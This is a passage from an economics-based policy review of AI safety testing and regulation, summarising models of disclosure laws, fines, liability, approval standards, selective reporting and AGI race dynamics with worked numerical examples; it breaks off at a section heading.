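So far we have considered only whether developers publish the results they have. Developers also decide whether to run a test, and a disclosure law can discourage them from running it. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) makes this argument in a theoretical study of sellers who can test a product in private.

For example, with the same scores, suppose that a test costs the equivalent of 0.05 in credit and that nobody has tested yet. Silent developers all get a credit of 0.5. A developer that tests in secret has an even chance of scoring above 0.5. If it does, it publishes its score, which averages 0.75 in such cases. If it doesn't, it stays silent and still gets 0.5. Its expected credit is therefore 0.625, which is 0.125 more than it would get without testing. That gain is larger than the cost of 0.05, so it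 should test.

Other developers have the same reason to test. As more of them test, the regulator becomes more suspicious of those that report nothing, which makes not testing less attractive. In the end, every developer tests and publishes the results.

Now suppose a well-enforced law makes developers publish every result they obtain. The regulator can infer that a silent developer has no result and credits it with 0.5. A developer that tests can no longer hide a bad score, so its expected credit is also 0.5, but it must also pay for the test. Therefore no developer tests, and the regulator learns nothing.

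*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares two effects of requiring firms to disclose what they know about their products' risks. Once firms have the information, a duty to disclose is better because consumers can use it. But firms acquire more information when they can keep bad news to themselves, and this second effect can be larger. Whether disclosure is mandatory stops mattering if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless, because a firm then gains nothing by hiding a risk from its customers. AI developers are unlikely to face such complete liability, because much of the potential harm exceeds what they could pay.

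Less testing isn't always a loss. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) points out that sellers may spend too much on finding out things that only help them get a better price. But a law does harm if it discourages safety evaluations whose results lead someone to act, for example by adding a safeguard or delaying a release.

The example exaggerates the danger because it assumes that a developer tests only to show the regulator the results. Developers also test to avoid lawsuits, reassure customers and fix their models before release. These reasons still apply under a disclosure law, though they are probably weakest for rare, severe harms to strangers.

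The obvious fix is to require developers to test as well as report. A developer can then no longer avoid bad news by skipping the test. This also helps with the problem Dye identified, because the regulator knows every developer should have a result and can treat silence as either concealment or a breach of the testing requirement.

A duty to test works only if the regulator can tell whether the developer ran the test and how hard it tried to bring out the model's capabilities. The duty therefore needs a standard for elicitation and a way to check that developers meet it. Among current laws, only the EU's comes close to combining all three. In California and New York, a developer that would rather not know about a risk can promise less testing in its framework.

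### Fines, bans and the decision to investigate

The threat of a fine or a ban may also fail to make firms investigate harm early. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) presents a model in which the fines and bans that lead to the best decisions by the regulator leave the firm with no reason to investigate at all.

The firm in their model divides a fixed amount of resources between developing a product and investigating its harm, which they call "responsible innovation". The more it devotes to the investigation, the more likely it is to learn the harm, but the less likely it is to finish the product. They cite OpenAI as an example of this trade-off. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, but the team did not receive them, and the company later disbanded it.

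The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market. If it knows the harm, it can ban the product or allow it and impose a fine, which can be no larger than the firm's profit. If it does not know the harm, it can investigate at a cost or try to ban the product as a precaution. It cannot impose a fine without proof. The payoffs, leaving aside the cost of any investigation, are:

| Outcome | Firm | Regulator | Society |
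|---|---|---|---|
| Harm known, product allowed | Profit − fine | Consumer benefit − harm + fine | Profit + consumer benefit − harm |
| Harm unknown, product allowed | Profit | Consumer benefit − expected harm | Profit + consumer benefit − expected harm |
| Product banned | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regulator ignores the firm's profit, so it tends to be too cautious. If profit and consumer benefit are both 1, as in the paper's numerical examples, a product with a known harm of 1.5 is worth 0.5 to society, but the regulator counts a loss of 0.5 and would ban it. A fine of at least 0.5, paid to consumers, makes the regulator willing to allow it.

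The right fines, budget and powers to ban can lead the regulator to make the same choices as someone concerned with all of society. Figueroa and colleagues then consider two cases for what the firm would do under those rules.

In the first case, the expected harm is below 2, the product's total value to society. An efficient regulator leaves the product on the market while the harm is unknown, and the firm keeps its full profit. If the firm investigates and reveals the harm, it may face a fine or a ban, and it can't earn more than if the harm had stayed unknown. It therefore spends everything on development.

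In the second case, the expected harm is above 2, and an efficient regulator bans the product unless someone shows that the harm is lower. The firm again has no reason to investigate, although the threat of a ban ought to give it a strong one. This is because the regulator also needs a reason to look for evidence that the product is acceptable, and since it ignores the firm's profit, it will look hard enough only if the fine transfers the whole profit to consumers. A firm that proves its product acceptable then pays a fine of 1 on a profit of 1, which leaves it with nothing, as a ban would.

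Society can get some investigation from the firm only by accepting worse decisions from the regulator. The proposed method lets the regulator ban products without proof, but keeps fines low enough for a firm with good evidence to make money. In some cases it also cuts the regulator's budget, which makes an unjustified ban more likely and gives the firm more reason to produce its own evidence. The method fails if the expected harm is no greater than the benefit to consumers, because the regulator would then allow the product anyway.

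Distorting the regulator's decisions to encourage the firm to investigate is not always worthwhile. In one numerical example, with an expected harm of 1.49, the firm should ideally devote 40% of its resources to investigating, but under the best available set of rules it devotes none. At an expected harm of 1.65, the distortion becomes worthwhile, and the firm devotes 38% against an ideal of 43%. These figures depend on the model's particular formulas, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it for any real industry.

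Figueroa and colleagues suggest relying on firms to investigate when investigation is expensive for regulators and does little damage to firms' chance of success. They put digital platforms in this group. AI regulators face high costs, but it is less clear that developers can spare the computing power and specialists. California's fines are low, as Figueroa and colleagues recommend for such industries, but a low fine encourages investigation when a firm without evidence risks losing its market, and SB 53 creates no such risk.

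In a version of the model with a second firm, the two compete for the whole market, and the outcome depends partly on resources spent on development and partly on luck. Each firm investigates less than a monopolist would, because safety work can make it lose the market. But everyone learns from either firm's findings, so the two firms together may still discover more than a monopolist would.

The result depends on how much luck matters. In one example, a monopolist spends 47.5% of its resources on investigation, which is also its chance of discovering the harm. When luck matters little, two competing firms spend nothing. With more luck, each spends about 18%, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is 33%. With much more luck, each spends about 31%, and their combined chance rises to 52%, above the monopolist's. The leading American AI developers are so close together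 that one of them could easily lose the lead by delaying for safety work. That suggests they are nearer the low-luck end of this range, where firms investigate least, though nobody has measured this.

The model fits AI imperfectly. It covers products that firms cannot easily modify once someone has found the harm, whereas a developer can often retrain an AI system or add safeguards. A test that leads to a cheap repair may pay for itself, so developers have more reason to investigate than the model implies. The model also excludes some technologies in which breakthroughs come suddenly as firms scale up. According to the paper, these could have several outcomes instead of one. Some AI abilities may also emerge suddenly with scale.

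For AI, the paper's most important simplification is that whatever the firm finds becomes public. AI developers can often keep a finding to themselves. The paper predicts that this ability to withhold findings would make regulators more cautious, which could lead a firm to investigate less, or to investigate more to avoid a precautionary ban.

### When more rivals leave the regulator knowing less

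Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, show why asking a developer's competitors can fail when a regulator distrusts that developer. In their model, a regulator must decide whether to approve a new technology. An incumbent firm earns money from the existing technology, while several entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the new one. If it does, the firm with the best new product takes the whole market. The firms know how good all the products are. The regulator knows only the probabilities, but can hear the firms' recommendations.

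An entrant that would win the new market recommends approval even if its product is harmful, because it has nothing to lose. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from its recommendation. The incumbent could lose what it earns now, so it recommends approval only if it would win the new market and earn more there. In the model, a firm earns more only by having a better product, so the regulator can trust the incumbent's recommendation.

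The incumbent stays silent about good products that would put it out of business. This becomes more common as the number of rivals grows, because the incumbent is less likely to have the best product. Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of being better than the existing one. With no rivals, the incumbent recommends approval half the time. With five firms in total, at least one new product is an improvement 97% of the time, but the incumbent has the best one and recommends approval only 19% of the time. With ten firms, the 19% falls to 10%.

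If the regulator approves a product only with good evidence, more competition leads to fewer approvals, even though the products on offer are better. Callander and Li find that such a regulator would do better to give the incumbent a monopoly. Their less drastic remedies include granting a temporary monopoly and letting the incumbent buy the rival with the best product.

With enough rivals, the regulator switches to approving by default, because the best of many products is likely to be good. If no entrant asks for approval, the regulator can still infer that the incumbent is the one who would win. If the incumbent nevertheless prefers the existing technology, the new one must be worse. But this combination becomes rarer as rivals multiply, so the regulator is less likely to find out when the winning product is harmful. In the model, the growing quality of the best product offsets this danger,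 but it no longer does so if all the products share a risk that none of the firms understands.

The result also depends on which pattern of behaviour the firms follow. Callander and Li assume that a firm speaks only when it could gain from the regulator's decision. They acknowledge another pattern in which all the firms tell the truth and the regulator can spot a single liar if there are at least three firms. They think this is unrealistic because it requires firms with nothing at stake to take part. AI developers do sometimes have a stake in exposing each other, since a rival's bad result could win them customers, though a scandal can also hurt the whole industry.

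Callander and Li mention AI as an example, but the firms in their model make only claims that nobody can check. They state that the model does not apply where firms can give the regulator hard information about outcomes. How far it applies to safety evaluations therefore depends on how much of a test result an outsider can verify.

A score is fairly hard information, because in principle someone with the same model, questions and tools could rerun the test and compare. The judgement a developer draws from the score is much softer. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient cannot verify because "best" is too vague. A developer's claim that its model poses "low" risk has much the same weakness. Elicitation falls in between, since a developer can document how many attempts it made but cannot easily prove that a better method would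 have found nothing.

Developers' incentives also depend on whether the regulator can repeat their tests. A developer in Europe has to treat its scores as checkable because the AI Office can do this. California has no such power, but its penalties for false statements still make a made-up score riskier than ordinary lobbying. Those penalties do little about an honest score from a weak test. A Californian official reading a system card is therefore somewhere between Grossman's buyer, who can count the apples, and Callander and Li's regulator, who cannot check what it is told.

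Having more developers report does not guarantee that the regulator learns more, even if it can fully check their evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that the effect can depend on whether disclosure or concealment is costly. If disclosure is costly, each developer may reveal less when it expects others to inform the regulator, and the regulator can end up worse off with more developers. If concealment is costly, each developer tends to reveal more as the others do, and under the paper's conditions adding developers does not leave the regulator worse off. This favours penalties for hiding results over relying on competition alone, provided that the regulator has some way of finding out what a developer hid.

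## Theory: when a developer stops testing and releases

A developer that tests a model also has to decide when to stop. Another week of testing may reveal a dangerous flaw, but the developer earns nothing from a model it has not released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The tests also cost money. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on statistical rules for ending evaluations, gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five attempts per item, which requires a million calls to the model.

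### One more week

Suppose each week of delay costs a developer $100 million. If it releases the model with a serious flaw, the flaw will cause $8 billion in harm, and the developer will bear a tenth of that through lawsuits and lost customers. If it finds the flaw before release, it can fix it cheaply. Testers tend to find the obvious problems early, so if they have found nothing yet, their chance of discovering the flaw halves each week.

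| Week of testing | Chance of finding the flaw | Expected harm avoided | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | $1,280 million | $128 million |
| 2 | 8% | $640 million | $64 million |
| 3 | 4% | $320 million | $32 million |
| 4 | 2% | $160 million | $16 million |
| 5 | 1% | $80 million | $8 million |

The developer tests for one week and releases, because a second week would cost it $100 million and save it only $64 million. If a week's delay also costs society $100 million, four weeks of testing would be best for society. The developer would test for a fourth week only if it had to bear more than about 60% of the harm.

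Society's cost of delay may be lower than the developer's, because some of the revenue the developer loses goes to its rivals. If rivals pick up half of the lost revenue, the fifth week of testing is worthwhile too. But customers also have to wait for a better product, which raises society's cost.

The developer probably bears a smaller share of the harms that matter most here than of other harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

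A developer could reply that it also learns from releasing a model. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyzes learning both from using a technology and from waiting. Waiting delays the technology's benefits, but it keeps open the option of halting if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. That option is most valuable when a release cannot be undone. A short test and a closely watched release may be reasonable for a chatbot that might give bad advice, because the developer can switch it off. Waiting is more valuable when a model might give out instructions for a weapon, because the developer cannot take them back.

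### When rivals are racing

How much a developer loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

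When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose more than it gains from achieving AGI. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda says they race because a catastrophe would affect each firm whether or not it took part, so each may as well try to win.

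In an invented example, five equal firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. Every firm loses 30 in a catastrophe, and otherwise the winner gains 10. Even the winner's expected result is negative (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2), so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one firm drops out and the other four carry on with the same risk, it still expects to lose 9. Staying in gives it a one-in-five chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to 7.6, so it stays in.

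Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine policies that reduce the number of firms, regulate their resources, help them commit to caution, or add a cautious public project to the race. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will go slowly, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A voluntary delay like the one Anthropic announced in November is a weak commitment because the company can end it at any time.

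Limits on computing power are harder to get right. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also lower the risk, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. A regulator would need to know whether the industry has more firms than that, which depends on disputed expert estimates of the danger.

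Reducing the number of firms would not remove all the pressure to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides that pressure into impatience, disregard for harm to others, and the contest between firms. Merging all the developers would end the contest, but the merged company would still bear only part of the harm to others.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose their balance of speed and safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If the risk is high, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

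Pausing is harder to sustain if a firm can keep a new model hidden for a while, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This somewhat supports requiring developers to report on models that only their staff use. But California keeps the internal-use summaries it receives confidential, so they do little to reassure a rival.

### Choosing a flattering moment

A developer in a hurry can also repeat a test until it gets a good result. Suppose an unsafe model passes a certain test 10% of the time. A developer that reports selectively might run the test five times in private and report only a pass. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten runs, it is 65%. A developer that stops at its first pass, with a limit of five runs, has the same 41% chance but runs fewer tests on average.

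The reported pass is genuine, but it is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose half of all models are unsafe, and a test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. After a pass in a single test, the chance that the model is unsafe is 10%. If the pass was the best result from five independent tests, the chance is 29%. The regulator can't tell which figure applies without knowing how many tests the developer ran.

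Optional stopping can mislead even when the developer publishes every attempt. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of attempts, and the developer's policy requires a rate below 5%. If the developer always runs 100 attempts, the model passes about 2% of the time. If the developer instead checks the results after every 20 attempts, up to 100, and stops as soon as the rate is below 5%, the model passes about 18% of the time. Most of those passes come at the first check, where the model passes if it did not misbehave in any of the 20 attempts.

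The best-of-five figure assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. If all five always gave the same result, the unsafe model would still pass only 10% of the time. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies a similar problem in public rankings of AI models. It cites a case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 and released the best. Because variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, the 27 would count as only 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how alike they are. Outsiders usually know neither the number of variants nor how alike they are, so the paper calculates how many hidden tries a published lead could survive under different assumptions.

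Even so, the effect can be large. In a simulation for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 variants privately and publishing the best raised a model's leaderboard score by about 50 points, from an average of 1,200. The leaderboard measures ability, and developers want a high score on it. The simulation shows how much hidden selection can distort a result, but it is not evidence that developers select their safety results this way.

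### A bound that holds whenever testing stops

Statisticians can remove the advantage of stopping tests at a favorable moment. An ordinary 95% guarantee assumes that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes newer methods whose guarantees hold however often someone checks the data and whenever the study stops. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply these methods to release decisions. They calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session with an AI system will produce a kind of failure testers have not yet seen.

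The method resembles a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. In a simple version:

1. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1.
2. Each session with one cuts the money to a tenth.
3. If the true chance is exactly 10%, the game is fair, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the chance is higher, the gambler loses on average.
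4. In a game that is fair or worse, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20.

If the gambler reaches $20, the developer can stop testing and conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. Reaching $20 takes 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. Checking after every session gives the developer no advantage, because the 1-in-20 limit covers the whole game. Early sessions tend to reveal many new failures, which would ruin a gambler who started betting at once, so Li and colleagues average over many starting points and bet sizes.

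They tried the method on records of real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using an AI judge for some of the labelling cut the sessions that needed a fully reliable check to 896 but raised the total to 8,943.

A 10% limit is far too loose for catastrophic failures. In the simple game, lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how severe a failure is, so it cannot rule out a very rare failure with enormous consequences.

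The method also cannot account for tests that the developer never reports. Each test may have up to a 5% chance of wrongly finding that the risk is below the limit. If a developer ran 20 independent tests in private, the chance of at least one such error could be as high as 64%, and the developer could publish only the test that made the error.

The method also assumes that testers draw tasks from the same mix that users will bring, or from one that differs in a known and limited way. A developer that tests mostly easy requests gets a limit that is valid only for easy requests. People who want to misuse a model search for its weak points, so a random sample of ordinary users is a poor guide to the failures they will find. Weak elicitation causes a similar problem, because the limit applies only to the model as the developer tested it. The developer also decides what counts as a failure and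 which failures are new. If it treats all leaks of private data as one kind of failure, only the first leak counts as new.

### When visible testing backfires

Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, finds that letting the regulator see all of a company's tests can leave both the regulator and the company worse off, even though no test goes unreported. Tests are free in Herresthal's model, so this result does not depend on the cost of testing, unlike Matthews and Postlewaite's argument that a disclosure duty can discourage testing.

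A company tests a product until a deadline, when a regulator decides whether to keep it on the market. Both want to keep a safe product and withdraw an unsafe one, but the regulator demands stronger evidence of safety. The regulator sees all the results and how long the company tested if testing is visible, but only what the company discloses if it is hidden.

For example, suppose both sides start out 90% sure that a product is safe. The regulator will keep it if the chance that it is safe is at least 80%, while the company would accept 40%. They have four weeks to test it. Each week of testing has a 50% chance of proving that a safe product is safe and a 25% chance of proving that an unsafe one is unsafe. Because proof comes faster for safe products, each week without proof either way lowers confidence, from 90% to 86%, then to 80%, 73% and finally 64%.

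If testing is visible, the company stops after two weeks, when the regulator is just willing to keep the product. Of every 100 products that reach this point without proof, 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe. Two more weeks would prove 60 of them safe and about 9 unsafe. The regulator would withdraw those 9 and also the 31 or so that remain unproven, of which 20 are safe. The company would rather keep all 100 than give up 20 safe products to remove 20 unsafe ones.

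If testing is hidden, the company can keep testing without risk to itself. If it finds proof of danger, it reports it, because even by its own standard it wants such a product withdrawn. Otherwise it says nothing. The regulator knows this, so when the company is silent, it infers that the product is about 97% likely to be safe and leaves it on the market. Hidden testing removes about 9 unsafe products that would have stayed on the market if testing had been visible.

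The result changes if the company's standard is closer to the regulator's. In this example, a company that demands more than a 50% chance of safety keeps testing even when the regulator can see the results. The table shows what happens to the same 100 products.

| Company's standard | Visible testing | Hidden testing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Testing stops after week two; all 20 unsafe products stay | Testing lasts four weeks; about 11 unsafe products stay |
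| 60% | Testing lasts four weeks; no unsafe products stay, but the regulator also withdraws 20 safe ones | Testing lasts four weeks; about 11 unsafe products stay |

The company's incentive to test also depends on what the regulator would do without further evidence. If the regulator would withdraw the product, testing can't make the company worse off, and in the main version of the model the company tests until the deadline even when the regulator can see the testing. California and New York let developers release models without approval, which is closer to the case where visible testing can backfire. Requiring approval before release would move them toward the first case.

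Secrecy helps only if the company would itself withdraw a product it knew was dangerous. In the example, a company with no safety standard would gain nothing from further tests and would run none, whether secret or visible. The model also leaves out the revenue a developer loses by waiting, which could make it stop testing early even when its tests are secret.

Herresthal finds that when visible testing would make the company stop early, the regulator does best by seeing the results only some of the time. In the example, a 47% chance of random inspection is just low enough that the company with the 40% standard keeps testing until the deadline. To calculate that figure, the regulator has to know how much risk the company would accept, which the company has good reason to misstate. If the regulator could instead require the company to test openly for all four weeks, it would get all the evidence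 without having to limit its inspections.

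## Theory: rules a regulator can set when the developer runs the tests

A regulator that can make a developer test openly still has to decide how much testing to demand and what to do with the results. It can withhold permission to release an AI model, order it off the market later, make the developer pay for harm, or charge a fee that only a developer with a safe model would want to pay. Economists have modelled all of these options, often with drugs or aircraft in mind. Most of the economic models assume the regulator sees the test results, which self-reporting by AI developers does not guarantee.

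### A trial, then approval or withdrawal

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer and a regulator who disagree about how dangerous a product is. In the first of two periods, the developer can sell to everyone or only to a group of trial users. In the second, it can sell to everyone or withdraw the product. Each additional user causes some harm to every household, including those that never use the product. This may harm the developer too, and the example below assumes it is harmed as much as one household.

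Suppose there are nine households. The product is worth 10 to each user after subtracting any harm to the user personally, so the developer can charge 10. Let *h* be the expected harm that each additional user does to each household.

- The developer gains 10 − *h* from each sale, so it releases at once if *h* is at most 10.
- A planner who counts everyone's gains and losses subtracts the harm to nine households and the developer. Each sale is worth 10 − 10*h*, so the planner releases at once only if *h* is at most 1.

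If *h* is 4, each sale earns the developer 6 and costs society 30.

Above 1, the planner runs a trial. Say the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 8, which averages 4, and a trial with one household reveals which it is. The trial's expected loss to society is 30. Half the time it shows that the product is harmless, and releasing it to all nine households is worth 90. Otherwise the planner withdraws it. If both periods count equally, the expected gain is 45 − 30 = 15.

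Without regulation, the developer would sell to all nine households in the first period. It would keep selling after learning that the harm was 8, because it would still gain 2 from each sale. Society's expected loss over the two periods would be 540.

The best size for the trial depends on a ratio:

Λ = (weight on the future ÷ weight on the present) × (expected later gain per user from deciding after the trial ÷ expected loss per trial user)

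In the example, this ratio is 1 × (5 ÷ 30), or about 0.17. A higher ratio justifies a larger trial, up to the size that is certain to be informative. The developer's ratio is higher than the planner's because the developer ignores most of the harm and is optimistic about the rest, so when it runs a trial, it includes too many people.

A limit on trial size is an odd result for anyone worried that AI developers test too little. Guerreiro and colleagues reach it because the trials in their model are limited releases, which expose the public to the product. They leave out red-teaming, in which experts probe a product for weaknesses. An in-house biology test exposes hardly anyone, so their argument for the limit does not apply to it.

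### Why a tax on harm is not enough

A regulator could instead tax the developer for the harm it does to others. This works if both sides hold the same beliefs. The developer pays 9*h* in tax on each sale and suffers *h* itself, so it faces the same calculation as the planner.

But the developer may sincerely believe its product is safer than the regulator thinks. If it puts the chance of the bad outcome at one in 16 instead of one in two, it expects *h* to be 0.5. It expects to pay 4.5 in tax and lose 0.5 itself, which leaves a gain of 5 per sale, so it sells to everyone. The tax bill can change the developer's mind only after the harm has occurred.

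The regulator could charge the tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This removes most of the problem, but an optimistic developer still underestimates the harm to itself. Suppose that in the second period the regulator expects *h* to be 1.05, slightly too high for release. A tax of 9.45 leaves a developer that expects no harm with 0.55 per sale, so it releases. The regulator would have to charge this developer another 1.05, and charge nothing extra to one that agreed with its estimate. Since the regulator can't observe what developers believe, all of them would claim to agree with it to avoid the extra charge.

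A simple tax can still produce the right decision in the second period if the regulator charges nothing when the product is worth releasing and takes all the revenue when it isn't. The first period is harder because the regulator wants a trial of a particular size, but at any single tax rate, more optimistic developers run larger trials. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could fix this by taking all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong size, but that would in effect be a limit on sales.

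Taxes also fail if the developer can't pay them. Suppose it can't pay more than its revenue of 10 per sale, and it now agrees with the regulator that the risk is one in two. If the bad outcome occurs, each sale causes the households 72 in harm, but the developer pays 10. It therefore expects to pay 5 in tax and suffer 4 in harm itself, so it still expects to gain 1 from each sale and releases.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limits on the number of users:

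1. If the regulator's own estimate of the harm is low enough, it allows full release.
2. If not, it allows only a trial of the size the planner would choose.
3. After the trial, it updates its estimate and either approves the product or orders its withdrawal.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so sells up to whatever limit the regulator sets. The regulator also doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance, because at each step it would choose to do what the rule requires. If a release can't be reversed, as when a developer publishes an AI system's weights, a trial has no value in the model, and the regulator allows or forbids release based on its first estimate.

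In this model everyone sees the results of the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues say their central problem is how both sides can learn about a risk that neither understands, not how to extract what the developer already knows, whereas an AI regulator faces both problems.

Hiding a bad result would not help the developer in the example, because the regulator orders withdrawal unless it gets good news. A weak test could help the developer. If the trial misses the danger half the time, there is still a one-in-three chance after a clean result that the harm is 8, so the expected harm is about 2.7 and the regulator should refuse. A clean result justifies approval only if the trial misses the danger no more than one time in seven. A regulator that wrongly believes the trial is perfect will approve, and one that doesn't know how often the trial misses the danger can't apply the rule.

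Developers sometimes run limited releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides both whether to hold the trial and what the results mean.

### Approval, withdrawal or liability

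Guerreiro and colleagues see Europe's approach as closer to their rule, and the American reliance on lawsuits as better suited to cases where developers understand the risks best. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare such approaches when a firm pays for tests before releasing a product and everyone keeps learning about it afterwards. They find that the best approach depends heavily on how much a good product benefits people who don't pay for it.

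Say a good product earns its developer 10 a month and gives the wider public another 5. A bad one also earns the developer 10, but society as a whole loses 30. With no regulation, the developer releases the product at once and never withdraws it.

Full liability would charge the developer 40 a month for a bad product, leaving it with a loss of 30, the same as society's. If we ignore the value of waiting for more evidence, society would keep the product on the market when the chance that it is good is above 67%. The developer would keep it only above 75%, because it bears all of the harm and receives only part of the benefit. Charging 30 instead lowers the developer's cutoff to 67%. But its gains and losses are then only two-thirds of society's, so it gains less from finding out whether the product is good and gives up on testing too soon.

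A regulator can order the same withdrawals that liability would produce, without charging the developer anything. The developer keeps more profit, so it will keep testing for longer before giving up. It may release earlier or later than under liability, depending on the costs and how fast evidence arrives.

With the power to approve products as well, the regulator controls both release and withdrawal, and the developer decides only whether to go on testing. The best policy then depends on the benefit to the wider public:

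- If that benefit is small, developers spend too long trying to get doubtful products approved. The regulator should set the standards a planner would choose and add some liability to discourage those attempts.
- If it is large, developers give up on promising products too early. The regulator should relax its standards and remove liability.

The second case gives some support to the argument that approval should protect a company from later lawsuits. AI developers might well ask for this protection if governments began to approve models. To apply this theory, a regulator would need to know how much of a model's benefit goes to people other than the developer, and nobody has a good estimate. Henry and colleagues' main model sets no limit on what a developer can pay, so it understates the case for requiring approval where the harm could bankrupt the developer.

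Henry and colleagues use aircraft as an example of lenient approval combined with heavy liability. American regulators let manufacturers certify much of their own work. According to a 2015 government audit cited in the paper, one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight, and two of the planes later crashed. The paper does not establish that delegation caused the crashes, but the threat of very large damages did not prevent them.

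### Standards that change with the results

McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, considers a developer that pays for its own tests and can give up at any time. He finds that the regulator should sometimes lower its approval standard after bad results instead of keeping it fixed.

Suppose the regulator gains 1 from approving a safe model and loses 4 from approving an unsafe one. Approval breaks even for the regulator when the model has an 80% chance of being safe, but the regulator initially requires 95%. Early tests lower the chance to 50%. Another round of tests would cost the developer $55 million, and approval is worth $100 million to it. The new tests will either prove the model unsafe or raise the chance that it is safe to exactly the level the regulator requires.

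| Regulator's standard | Chance of approval | Developer's expected revenue | Does it continue? | Regulator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 53% | $53 million | No | 0 |
| 85% | 59% | $59 million | Yes | 0.15 |

If the regulator keeps to 95%, the developer gives up and the regulator gets nothing. If the regulator drops to 85%, the developer continues, and the regulator still approves only when it expects to benefit.

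In McClellan's full solution, evidence arrives continuously. The standard stays fixed until the developer is about to quit, then falls just enough to keep it testing. It does not rise again if the results improve, and it falls further only if they reach a new low. If the results become bad enough, the regulator rejects the product.

As a result, products approved after long testing are more often bad. In the example, 5% of models approved at the first standard are unsafe, compared with 15% at the second. That may be tolerable for a drug with moderate side effects. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, the regulator's break-even point would be much closer to 100%, leaving it little room to lower the standard.

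McClellan also considers developers that know something about their product before testing starts. The regulator would like to give quick approval to those with good reason for confidence, but then every developer would claim to be confident. His solution is a fast track with a lower initial standard. If the results fall to a set level, the developer loses its place on the fast track and faces a stricter standard than before, which later eases.

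For example, suppose 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass a first test. A confident developer believes its model is 90% likely to be safe, so it expects an 83% chance of passing. A doubtful developer believes its model is 50% likely to be safe, so it expects a 55% chance. Approval is again worth $100 million, and the ordinary track is worth $75 million to the confident developer and $60 million to the doubtful one. If failing the fast track leaves a developer with nothing, the fast track is worth $83 million to the confident developer, which chooses it, and $55 million to the doubtful one, which stays on the ordinary track. If failure instead returned a developer to a position worth $30 million, the fast track would be worth about $69 million to the doubtful developer, so it would claim to be confident.

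The regulator has to carry out the threat, but once a developer has dropped out of the fast track, the regulator may prefer to return to a normal standard. Developers that expect this will bluff. McClellan's falling standard depends less on promises. He shows the same outcome is possible even if the regulator can't bind itself, as long as the developer has no private information.

Both rules require the regulator to see every result. McClellan argues that this is reasonable for drugs, because a regulator can make companies register trials before they start. The rules also require the regulator to have the power to refuse approval. In California or New York, a developer discouraged by its tests can release the model anyway.

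### Fees that unsafe applicants won't pay

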